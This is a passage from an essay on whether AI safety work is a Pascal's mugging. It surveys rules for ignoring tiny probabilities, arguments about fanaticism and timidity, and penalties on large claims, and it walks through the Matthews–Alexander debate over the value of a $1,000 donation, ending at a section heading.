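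Tail discounting also avoids a fault of the simplest rule, under which a person who has two options with equally tiny chances of success cannot prefer the one with the better prize. But tail discounting lets people pay for things they could have had for free, because a chance that is large enough to count on its own can become too small to count when it is one stage in a longer gamble. Kosonen thinks this may be among the hardest problems for every rule of this kind.

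Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and a woman holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize if she gets at least five numbers right out of seven. The probability of that is 1 in 1,000. If she succeeds, the seller will offer to swap her ticket for one that pays an enormous prize if all seven are right, which will by then have a probability of 1 in 100. She knows that she would accept. Today, however, the chance of getting all seven right is 1 in 100,000, so she gives it no weight, and the swap looks to her like throwing a good ticket away. She therefore pays the seller a small fee never to make the offer, although she could have kept her ticket for nothing by saying no. (Kosonen tells this story, without these probabilities, against the related proposal that people should ignore whatever they know will not happen.)

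Something similar could happen with precautions against AI. A person whose credence in extinction is 1 in 100,000 might expect a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing evidence that would raise that credence to 1%. If she applies Buffon's threshold, she will pay nothing today for safeguards that take years to build, even though she can foresee that she will want them badly if the evidence arrives.

Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also stop people from acting when their combined chance of success is large. Rethink Priorities presents an example from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion separate actions would each require a moderate sacrifice and reduce the risk by one in a billion. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody acts. Under Condorcet's threshold, a million people who each have a one-in-a-million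 chance of stopping the asteroid would also do nothing. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one would have succeeded had they all tried is about 63%.

Kosonen also describes a case where the neglected chance is a chance of harm. Someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment's excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is small enough to ignore, so the shot improves each person's prospects. But it will very probably injure someone. She concludes that people who ignore small probabilities must give up the principle that an option is better overall if it gives each person better prospects.

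The natural repair is to judge the choices together, so that nobody ignores a chance if the combined chance is above the threshold. Kosonen objects that the operator of an asteroid defence system should then fire it if a great many other systems exist, but not if hers is the only one, even when the others are far away and she cannot affect what their operators do. The repair also works only for chances that are sufficiently independent. If a million people pay the same stranger who promises each of them a magical reward, their combined chance of getting one is hardly better than one person's, because every reward depends on whether he has magical powers.

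### When the evidence is too coarse

Some tiny probabilities are well known. A fair American roulette wheel lands on 12 one time in 38, so the chance of six 12s in a row is about 1 in 3 billion. A one-in-a-billion credence that some new technology will kill everyone is much less certain, and the person who gives it could probably be persuaded to say one in a million or one in a trillion instead. Monton calls such probabilities amorphous and thinks we should ignore them, partly because we cannot work out precise figures for the immense number of remote possibilities.

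Rethink Priorities develops this into a reason for rounding down that does not depend on a fixed threshold. Evidence supports only limited precision. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. If our evidence cannot distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero, we may treat the two alike in our decisions, so the cut-off depends on the quality of the evidence. Some arbitrariness remains, because one still has to decide how much uncertainty justifies rounding down.

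But if our evidence about AI is too coarse to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁷ from one of 10⁻³, it supports treating the risk as zero no better than treating it as 10⁻³. Rethink Priorities admits that its argument is least convincing in cases like this. The chance that a missile would stop the asteroid lies somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, and the point at which the missile is worth its cost falls inside that range, so rounding down looks reckless. Rethink Priorities suggests that a person may act on a figure from higher in the range, because failing to stop an asteroid is worse than wasting a missile.

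Here the stakes really do push a number upward, which does no harm unless the person later reports that number as her credence.

Rounding down is easier to defend when there are many remote possibilities, some favoring an option and others counting against it. The missile might save everyone, but a terrorist might also steal it and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Counting only the more vivid possibility will badly bias the answer, and ignoring both may bias it less. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends rounding down only where there is little specific evidence about the probabilities and several unlikely events would matter to the decision.

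Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* argues that people may ignore risks that are abnormal enough, rather than risks whose probability falls below a numerical threshold. This should help when a risk is divided into smaller risks, because each part is less probable than the whole but need not be more abnormal. It would not settle much about AI, since people who disagree about the probability of extinction are likely to disagree about how abnormal it would be.

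### Precautions against one-in-a-million risks

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, has heard people say that they must be falling for Pascal's wager because they work on a catastrophe they put at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. He thinks this is a mistake, because societies routinely take precautions against risks as small as one in a million and consider it prudent.

Lewis's main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than one in a million flights. Airliners still carry more than one engine and can land after losing one, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Perhaps one building collapses per million structure-years, and we still want buildings inspected carefully. In an election with more than ten million voters, the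 chance of casting the deciding vote can be below one in a million, but few people think voters have fallen for a Pascalian trick. Astronomers search for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although Lewis puts the chance of such a collision at one in a million to one in ten million per century.

Lewis grants that some of these precautions may be excessive. Airlines, for example, might be overspending on safety. But someone who thinks so should show that the cost exceeds the probability multiplied by the loss, and a probability of one in a million is not enough to show that. He makes no claim about much smaller probabilities, and allows that different rules may be appropriate at 10⁻⁶⁰.

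Most of Lewis's examples involve risks that many people run many times. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of a crash per flight means several crashes a year. Lewis acknowledges this difficulty and considers someone who crosses a road without looking. He estimates the chance of injury at about 8 in a million per crossing, which adds up to about one in six over sixty years of daily crossings. People judge the habit to be foolish, rather than a single crossing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises a similar objection to Greaves and MacAskill's appeal to seatbelts and helmets. It accepts that wearing them is sensible because it reduces one's overall risk, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of some very large benefit.

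This objection is weakest against asteroid defence. We have only one Earth, so the losses would not average out across many, and a century is already a long period over which to add up the risk. Asteroid defence is also the example most like extinction from AI. But looking for asteroids is cheap, so most people's approval of it is weak evidence that they would approve of costly measures against an equally improbable danger.

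### Where estimates of AI extinction fall

The table applies the proposed thresholds to a person's credence that AI will cause extinction this century. It treats extinction as a single outcome and the century as a single period, because even a large risk could be divided into pieces small enough to round down to zero. Lewis's figure differs from the others because he argues only that risks of one in a million or more deserve ordinary cost-benefit treatment, and leaves open how to treat smaller ones.

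| Credence | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Lewis (1 in a million) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1% or 0.1% | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| 10⁻⁴ | on the line | counts | counts | counts |
| 10⁻⁵ | ignore | counts | counts | counts |
| 10⁻⁶ | ignore | ignore | counts | counts |
| 10⁻⁷ | ignore | ignore | open | counts |

None of these thresholds justifies ignoring a credence of 0.1% or more, and Greaves and MacAskill offered 0.1% as a cautious minimum. Someone whose credence is 5% would have to lower it by a factor of more than 500 before even Buffon's threshold applied. To persuade her to lower it, a critic has to argue about the evidence on AI, and a rule about small probabilities does not help with that. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* accordingly argues that discounting small probabilities to zero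 does not undermine longtermism.

If Buffon's threshold is correct and binding, someone whose evidence supports 10⁻⁵ would be making an error by refusing to round down, and if Condorcet's is, so would someone at 10⁻⁶. She would be wrong to spend money on the risk, but her probability would still be right and she should keep reporting it. Calling the risk "negligible" would tell her readers much less, because a follower of Buffon uses the word for anything under 1 in 10,000, while a follower of Monton uses a threshold 200 billion times smaller. *Epsilon is not a probability, it's a cop-out* similarly criticizes people who answer "epsilon", the mathematician's symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity, when asked for a probability. A forecaster who can't be precise can still say "somewhere below 1 in 100,000".

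## Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers who recommend ignoring small probabilities usually want to avoid fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines this as the view that, for any finite value v and any probability ε above zero, however small, there is a finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. Wilkinson accepts this view.

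Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good of value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some value V large enough that a chance ε of getting V is better than the sure good. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/ε. If the sure good is saving a million lives and ε is 10⁻³⁰, V has to exceed 10³⁶ lives, and Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives is far above that. But a fanatic doesn't accept every improbable gamble. She would save one person for certain rather than take a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving a billion.

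*Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Greaves and MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism. Fanaticism is a way of choosing, so it cannot by itself make anyone's estimate of extinction risk too high. But some proposed ways of avoiding fanaticism involve changing one's credences, always by lowering them.

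### The mugger's offer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the standard example in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is incomparably larger.

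Yudkowsky was worried about how a strictly calculating AI would respond. In one formal version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit in the computer program needed to state a hypothesis halves its probability. The hypothesis that a stranger has magic powers needs a long program, so it starts out extremely improbable. But adding one arrow to the expression for the number of victims hardly lengthens the program. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and a threat made as a joke by a philosopher could determine everything the AI does. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution, but he wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

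Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to take the wallet and bring back 100 livres tomorrow, and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, which would have an expected value of 20 livres at that probability. Pascal still refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100, and doubts that he has that much money.

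The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal gives 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to the claim that the man has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 10¹⁸ happy days in return. The expected gain in days is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over the wallet. He had a good defence against the offer of 20,000 livres, lowering his credence as the promise grew, but he gave it up when he named a single credence for every possible promise before hearing how big this one was. Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's numbers are too small to raise the real difficulty. Yudkowsky would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸.

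Pascal's wager differs from the mugging in two ways. The wager offers an infinite reward, whereas Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are finite. The wager also rewards belief in God, which gives people a practical reason to acquire that belief. The mugger wants only the wallet, which Pascal can hand over while still thinking him a liar. Someone applying the wager's reasoning to AI would argue that people should come to believe extinction is likely because they would then work harder to prevent it. That would be a clear case of the inflation claim, but multiplying a small credence by a large loss leaves the credence unchanged.

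The best-known objection to the wager is also weaker against the mugging. The objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and it is easy to argue that their infinite rewards cancel out. The mugging involves finite amounts, which cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that paying the mugger might just as well cause the deaths as prevent them, and another replied that people keep their word more often than by chance. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference between the two probabilities would determine whether to pay.

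### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

It is hard to state a general rule that permits refusing to pay the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate this with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

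| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 sextillion |

Each trade looks worth taking on its own, but a woman who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. She can respond in three ways. She can approve of the whole series, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. She can refuse one of the trades however many years the devil adds, which they call timidity. Or she can prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first ticket to the last, which denies transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

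No theory avoids all three. Suppose a theory is never timid, so a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in its probability. A chain of such trades can then bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero, and transitivity implies that the last gamble is better than the sure thing at the start.

Denying transitivity has an obvious drawback, since the woman might pay the devil to return her first ticket and then begin the same trades again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set that option aside and compare the other two.

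Timidity has strange results even when the probabilities are moderate, though it sounds like common sense. Imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000 lives when it works, but it fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. Her next design also fails 1% of the time, and saves 100,000 when it works and 998 when it fails. Each redesign saves ten times as many people as the last when it works and one fewer when it fails. The thousandth saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails, so the raffle then has a 9.9% chance of saving anyone. A theory that ranks this machine no higher than the original, because the chance has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, must reject at least one of the redesigns.

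The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. But then the importance of helping people now could depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies, because those lives may already have brought the world close to the limit. An upper limit also leads to extreme caution. Suppose a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, a timid person will refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails.

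Even with an upper limit on value, a long shot can determine which policy someone prefers. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too. If they are right, the world is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past, the world is far from the limit, and helping a few people adds more. Someone who accepts the limit may therefore choose a policy that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true over one that helps everyone if it is false.

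Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently long life to any life of guaranteed finite length. Since an infinite life would be better still, she also prefers any chance of an infinite life, however small, to a guaranteed finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably devote almost all their resources to looking for infinite value, and would continue until they were completely certain of failure. Recklessness also violates a principle that seems beyond dispute. In a suitable version of the St Petersburg game, a reckless player would trade any prize she won for another turn, although that turn is no better than the one she has just had.

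Someone who doubts that recklessness is right may also still have to be reckless. Suppose that she has a credence of 99% in a moral theory with an upper limit on value and 1% in a theory without one, and handles her moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that, if she also follows the theories wherever they agree, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The second theory's utility function is unbounded, which makes hers unbounded, so she must be reckless too. They suggest that this may be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility.

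Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, argues that when a formal theory leads to paradox, people can set it aside without being irrational, as they have done for most of history. Pascal could then refuse the mugger. But a tool that breaks at 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life may still work well for eight billion deaths, and the interesting cases about the future of humanity lie between the two.

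### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson begins with a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other researches how to run minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The donation might have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed, but success would mean infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he argues that we should give to the research.

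He distrusts the intuition because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are good evidence that we should not trust an urge to ignore a 1% chance, but weaker evidence about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because a person may understand how small that chance is and still refuse the gamble.

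Monton objects that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well for people who repeat a gamble many times, but nobody lives long enough for a fanatical gamble to pay off. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for their own sake. In moral matters, he says, countless agents make choices, so the gambles will eventually pay off for the world as a whole. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, this would take far more choices than humans will ever make, so Wilkinson has to suggest that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many people making decisions.

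His positive arguments do not assume that we should maximise expected value. One concerns scale. Suppose a woman would not give up saving 1,000 people for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, but would give up saving one person for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving N. If the numbers of people in the choice she accepts are multiplied by 1,000, she must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 1,000 × N. She refuses this gamble, although the two choices have the same structure.

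She could be consistent by refusing to give up even the most trivial sure benefit for the one-in-a-billion chance. But then there would be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, arbitrarily close together, such that an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to believe than fanaticism.

Economists who favour bounded utility accept that scale matters and that people should maximise expected utility, but they hold that utility approaches a ceiling as value grows. Pascal can then refuse the mugger. If no reward can be worth more to him than a million happy days, a promise he gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. Wilkinson replies that a ceiling makes sense for money or apples, which matter less to us the more we have, but not for value itself, because the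 thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. A defender can answer that the ceiling expresses caution about risk and does not rank some lives below others, but must still accept caution as extreme as in the coin toss above.

Wilkinson's most elaborate argument uses a principle called stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Suppose a woman compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number, and thinks the gamble is no better. The total value also includes everything else of value in the history of the world, about which she is very unsure. If her uncertainty is wide enough, and extreme possibilities are likely enough, the gamble gives her a higher chance of reaching every level of total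 value than saving the one life does, so it is better by stochastic dominance. This holds, for example, if her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and she thinks there is at least an even chance that her estimate is wrong by a billion lives or more.

The result is odd for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose all her uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and years of archaeology would remove it. She must prefer the long shot now, even though she knows that whatever she learned there, she would no longer think it better. A fanatic avoids this because she prefers the long shot before and after the excavation. Wilkinson also cites work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that our actual uncertainty about the universe is wide enough to require us to take many such gambles, at least at probabilities of one in a billion and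 probably well below.

The outcome of this dispute has little bearing on ordinary estimates of AI risk. Suppose that losing humanity's whole future counted as no worse than a trillion deaths, a tiny number compared with 10⁵² lives. A 0.1% chance of extinction would still be as bad as a billion deaths. In a later paper, *How to neglect the long term* (2023), Wilkinson considers options that have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of improving the far future. He argues that even at such low probabilities, critics who rule out longtermism on moral grounds alone face severe theoretical problems and would do better to dispute the facts.

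### Promises that become less credible as they grow

The other way to refuse the mugger is to lower one's credence as the promise grows, as Pascal did with the 20,000 livres. If credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. In that case the stakes do bear on credence, so the reply that they bear only on action needs an exception.

The economist Robin Hanson (2007) proposed a penalty of this kind in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Other readers had suggested treating worlds in which many people are harmed as improbable. Hanson thought it more promising to doubt the link between such harm and what any random person claims to be able to cause. If one person's choice determines the fate of N others, someone who knows only that she is one of those N + 1 people should put the chance that she is the chooser at about 1/N. A threat to a trillion people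 is then a thousand times as credible as a threat to a quadrillion, so the expected number of deaths is the same for both.

The penalty has a good rationale, but it does not cover every case. Bostrom's mugger offers all 10¹⁸ days of life to Pascal himself, so the penalty would have to count days instead of people to affect the offer much. The penalty can also make a true claim nearly impossible to establish. Someone who really does control the fate of 10⁵² people would start with odds of 10⁻⁵² that she does. Even if each piece of evidence were 10,000 times as likely if she does as if she doesn't, she would need thirteen independent pieces to reach even odds.

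Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes another route in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He treats an estimate of how much good an action does as a noisy measurement, to combine with what we already know about actions in general. Suppose that before looking at the estimate we think most actions do roughly no good, with larger effects ever rarer in both directions. If both this prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, and the prior centres on zero, then

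adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values are spread. Suppose the prior for charities of a given size has a standard deviation of 10 lives, and so a variance of 100. Careful trials suggest that one charity saves 20 lives, with a standard error of 5. Its adjusted estimate is 20 × 100/125, or 16 lives. A rough calculation suggests that another saves 1,000 lives, with a standard error of 1,000. Its adjusted estimate is 1,000 × 100/1,000,100, or about 0.1 lives. If its founders then claim a million lives, with a standard error of a million, the adjusted estimate falls to about 0.0001 lives.

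This happens because the error grows with the claim. If the charity could show that it saves 1,000 lives with a standard error of only 5, the adjusted estimate would be 800. The result also depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the probability of a value above 1,000 has more than two thousand zeros after the decimal point, which amounts to assuming that no charity could be that good. Anyone who thinks that a few actions, such as eradicating smallpox, do thousands of times more good than most should use a prior with heavier tails, which would shrink large estimates much less.

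### Applying the penalties to extinction from AI

Karnofsky's adjustment would reduce the figures that Greaves and MacAskill give for AI safety to almost nothing. On their main estimate, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of one life per $100, which is generous compared with the 0.025 lives that bednets save for that amount, and the error is as large as the estimate. The adjusted estimate is then a trillionth of a life per $100, and bednets do 25 billion times as much good.

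A critic cannot infer from this adjustment that the 0.1% chance of catastrophe is too high, because the adjustment applies only to the overall figure of a trillion. The error may lie entirely in the estimate of 10²⁴ future lives used to calculate that figure.

Hanson's penalty, too, applies to claims of influence. In a lottery with a million tickets, each holder should doubt that hers will win, even though some ticket will. Similarly, a donor should be very reluctant to believe that her cheque will decide whether humanity survives, and so should an engineer about her code. But this gives neither of them a reason to think that humanity will survive, because a species can die out without any individual having much influence over the outcome, as most extinct species did.

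The penalty does count against the idea that our generation will settle whether 10⁵² people ever live. About 10¹⁰ people would be deciding whether all the others exist, so a strict application would give the idea prior odds of about 10⁻⁴². But the idea could be false in several ways. The future could be vast, with people in later centuries having just as much influence over it. Our actions could make no difference. Or there may never be many more people, which could be because of early extinction. The doomsday argument is a similar argument that humanity will probably end sooner than we had supposed. Someone who lowers her credence in a vast future for Hanson's reason may therefore have to raise her credence in extinction.

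Yudkowsky has complained that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for the feeling of being robbed when they hear about a cause with very high stakes, whether or not its probability is low. He thinks the wager fails because its probability is tiny, and that high stakes are no sign of a tiny probability. A listener who hears about 10⁵² lives and concludes that the danger must be far-fetched is making the reverse of the mistake that critics suspect longtermists of making, because she lets the stakes lower her credence rather than raise it.

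She would have a better reason for doubt if the person describing the stakes also wanted her money. The mugger profits from naming a large number, and a charity might too, so their claims are weaker evidence. But if she distrusts the charity, she should give its claims less weight and look at the other evidence about AI, which may support a higher or lower credence than she had.

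## Which probability is supposed to be tiny

People who call work on AI safety a Pascal's mugging mean that it relies on a tiny probability, but they often don't say which one. There are three candidates:

1. The chance of extinction: the probability that AI kills everyone.
2. The chance of a vast future: the probability that humanity has an enormous number of descendants if AI does not kill everyone.
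3. The chance of making a difference: the probability that a particular person or donation prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened.

A longtermist who wants to know how much good a donation does multiplies the last two by the size of the future:

expected gain = chance of making a difference × chance of a vast future × lives in that future

The probability in this sum is the donor's chance of preventing extinction. The chance of extinction itself only sets an upper limit on that probability, because nobody can prevent a catastrophe that was not going to happen. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a donor's chance of making a difference is at most 1%, but it could be far lower. Someone might put extinction at 50% and still think that their own $1,000 has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing it.

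The charge that stakes inflate estimates concerns only the probability of extinction. A critic who means one of the other two probabilities could be right that it is tiny even if every published estimate of extinction risk is accurate.

### Matthews and Alexander on a $1,000 donation

Dylan Matthews wrote for Vox about a 2015 conference he attended at Google for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. When he raised doubts about AI, attendees commonly answered that even a very, very small chance of reducing the risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future (reproduced in Ball 2021, *My expected value is bigger than yours*). Matthews replied that the same logic would oblige us to pay $10 to a wizard who says his spell will save humanity, which is another version of Pascal's mugging.

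Both the attendees and Matthews were talking about the chance of making a difference. Matthews wrote, for example, that a $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, might lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, or by only 10⁻⁶⁶. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, the larger reduction saves 10³⁵ lives on average, and the smaller saves less than a trillionth of one. Matthews did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to say which figure was closer to the truth, and he thought the case for donating depended on knowing that.

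Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, answered that we can tell, because "nothing is ever 10^-66". He imagined a researcher about to switch on a hostile superintelligence. A tornado carries the man off, a meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his body, reporting that Trump and Sanders have tied in the 2016 election and that he has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander's rough probabilities, with the first three per second, were these:

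| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tornado | 10⁻¹² |
| Meteorite | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Terrorist bomb | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Trump runs against Sanders | 10⁻⁴ |
| The election is a tie | 10⁻² |
| Two lottery wins in a row | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| All of them | 10⁻⁶⁵ |

Anyone who puts the effect of the donation at 10⁻⁶⁶ is therefore saying that it is ten times less likely to save humanity than all this is to happen. (The figure for Trump against Sanders looks much too low now, since Trump won his party's nomination and Sanders came second in his. Making it a thousand times higher would still leave 10⁻⁶².)

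Alexander shows that ignorance is no reason to choose a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. Choosing that number means being enormously confident that the donation will fail, and Matthews had offered only doubts. His argument would work with a somewhat larger number, but one nearly as hard to believe. Spending $1,000 on bednets saves about 0.25 lives, by the figure Greaves and MacAskill use. If there is a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² lives, as Bostrom allowed, bednets do more good only if the donation's chance of success is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵¹. Alexander's chain of coincidences, even with the lottery wins left out, is more probable than that.

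Matthews has a better case if the future is smaller. Boing Boing (2015) quotes a more modest estimate from his article, that about 3 quadrillion people will ever live if humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends. Even an effect of 10⁻¹⁷, his more generous number, would then save 0.03 lives, fewer than bednets would. An effect of 10⁻¹⁵ would save 3 lives, far more than bednets would. Nobody can measure the difference between those two effects, and neither is absurd in the way that 10⁻⁶⁶ is. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply an effect of 10⁻¹¹ for $1,000, a million times Matthews's larger number, but that depends on their unsupported estimate of what a billion dollars would achieve.

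The chain of coincidences also leaves open whether the donation does more good than harm. Matthews worried that the main way to work on the problem was to do more AI research, which might itself bring the catastrophe closer. A donation with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-billion chance of causing it would do more harm than good, even though both chances are far larger than 10⁻⁶⁶. Carey (2015) answered in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that safety work also includes forecasting, talking to politicians and trying to advance safety research faster than AI itself. He thought it would be odd if all of these increased the risk.

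Carey also accused Matthews of mistaking uncertainty for improbability. Matthews had given reasons to be unsure whether human-level AI is possible and whether intelligence would give it power over people, and Carey thought someone unsure about such questions should guess closer to 50%. That is reasonable for those questions, but it is little help in estimating what one donation can do. Carey's comparison with political campaigning is more useful, and resembles Lewis's point that voters accept very long odds. He quoted Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result.

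Two other replies missed Matthews's point because they addressed how likely the catastrophe is. MIRI complained that he had misunderstood its position, which was that the risk was both high-stakes and high-probability. Alexander noted that the yearly chance of a giant asteroid hitting the planet is far above 10⁻⁶⁶ and that the argument for reducing existential risk applies to asteroids too. Matthews could have agreed that AI would probably kill everyone and still doubted that $1,000 would change that.

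In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong in 2015 to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist, and says he now trusts the people who predicted its rise much more. He does not return to the arithmetic of donations, but he names three people he met at the conference, Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who went on to do influential work on AI. Their careers show that individuals can affect the field, but Matthews chose these three knowing how they had turned out. A commenter on the forum version of his essay pointed out that whether such people have changed the risk is a separate debate.

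### The same confusion in 2026

In Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* (2026), Ozy Brennan reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody put the chance at one in a sextillion and said the work was still worth doing for the sake of septillions of future people. Brennan would put the chance at about 1% if forced to give a number. That is roughly the share of Americans who are in prison or jail, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

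These answers are poor evidence about the real risk. Brennan acknowledges the selection effect, and adds that an estimate of 50% can seem moderate among colleagues who say 99%. But the answers do show that these people are not relying on a tiny chance of extinction. Brennan's conclusion is also about regulation, and a government is much more likely than one person to make a difference. A reader who works in AI safety suggested a stronger version of the critics' complaint, which is that the risk may be substantial but a typical person can change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

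Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates that complaint with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance that he can, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%. His answer is unpersuasive because the relevant probability is that giving him your wallet will change how the coin lands, and a high risk of hell doesn't make that more likely.

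Thornley still thinks that AI safety is not a mugging, because the chance that you personally avert doom is high enough. He bases this on your being at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak support, because the same is true of millions of other people, and a message could reach these leaders through a chain of acquaintances without changing anybody's mind.

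The comments under the post offer two better answers. The first is that "the risk is high" is a good reply when the question is what a government should do. That reply assumes a government could reduce a high risk, which both sides of the exchange accepted as safe enough to leave unstated. The second is that small contributions can add up, as in Chappell's asteroid example. Suppose 10,000 people who spend their careers on AI safety together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, which is worth 8,000 lives even if only the eight billion people alive today count. Somebody would still have to argue that one percentage point is realistic, but this argument for the work doesn't depend on a vast future or a tiny probability.

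### Why a higher risk can leave the stakes unchanged

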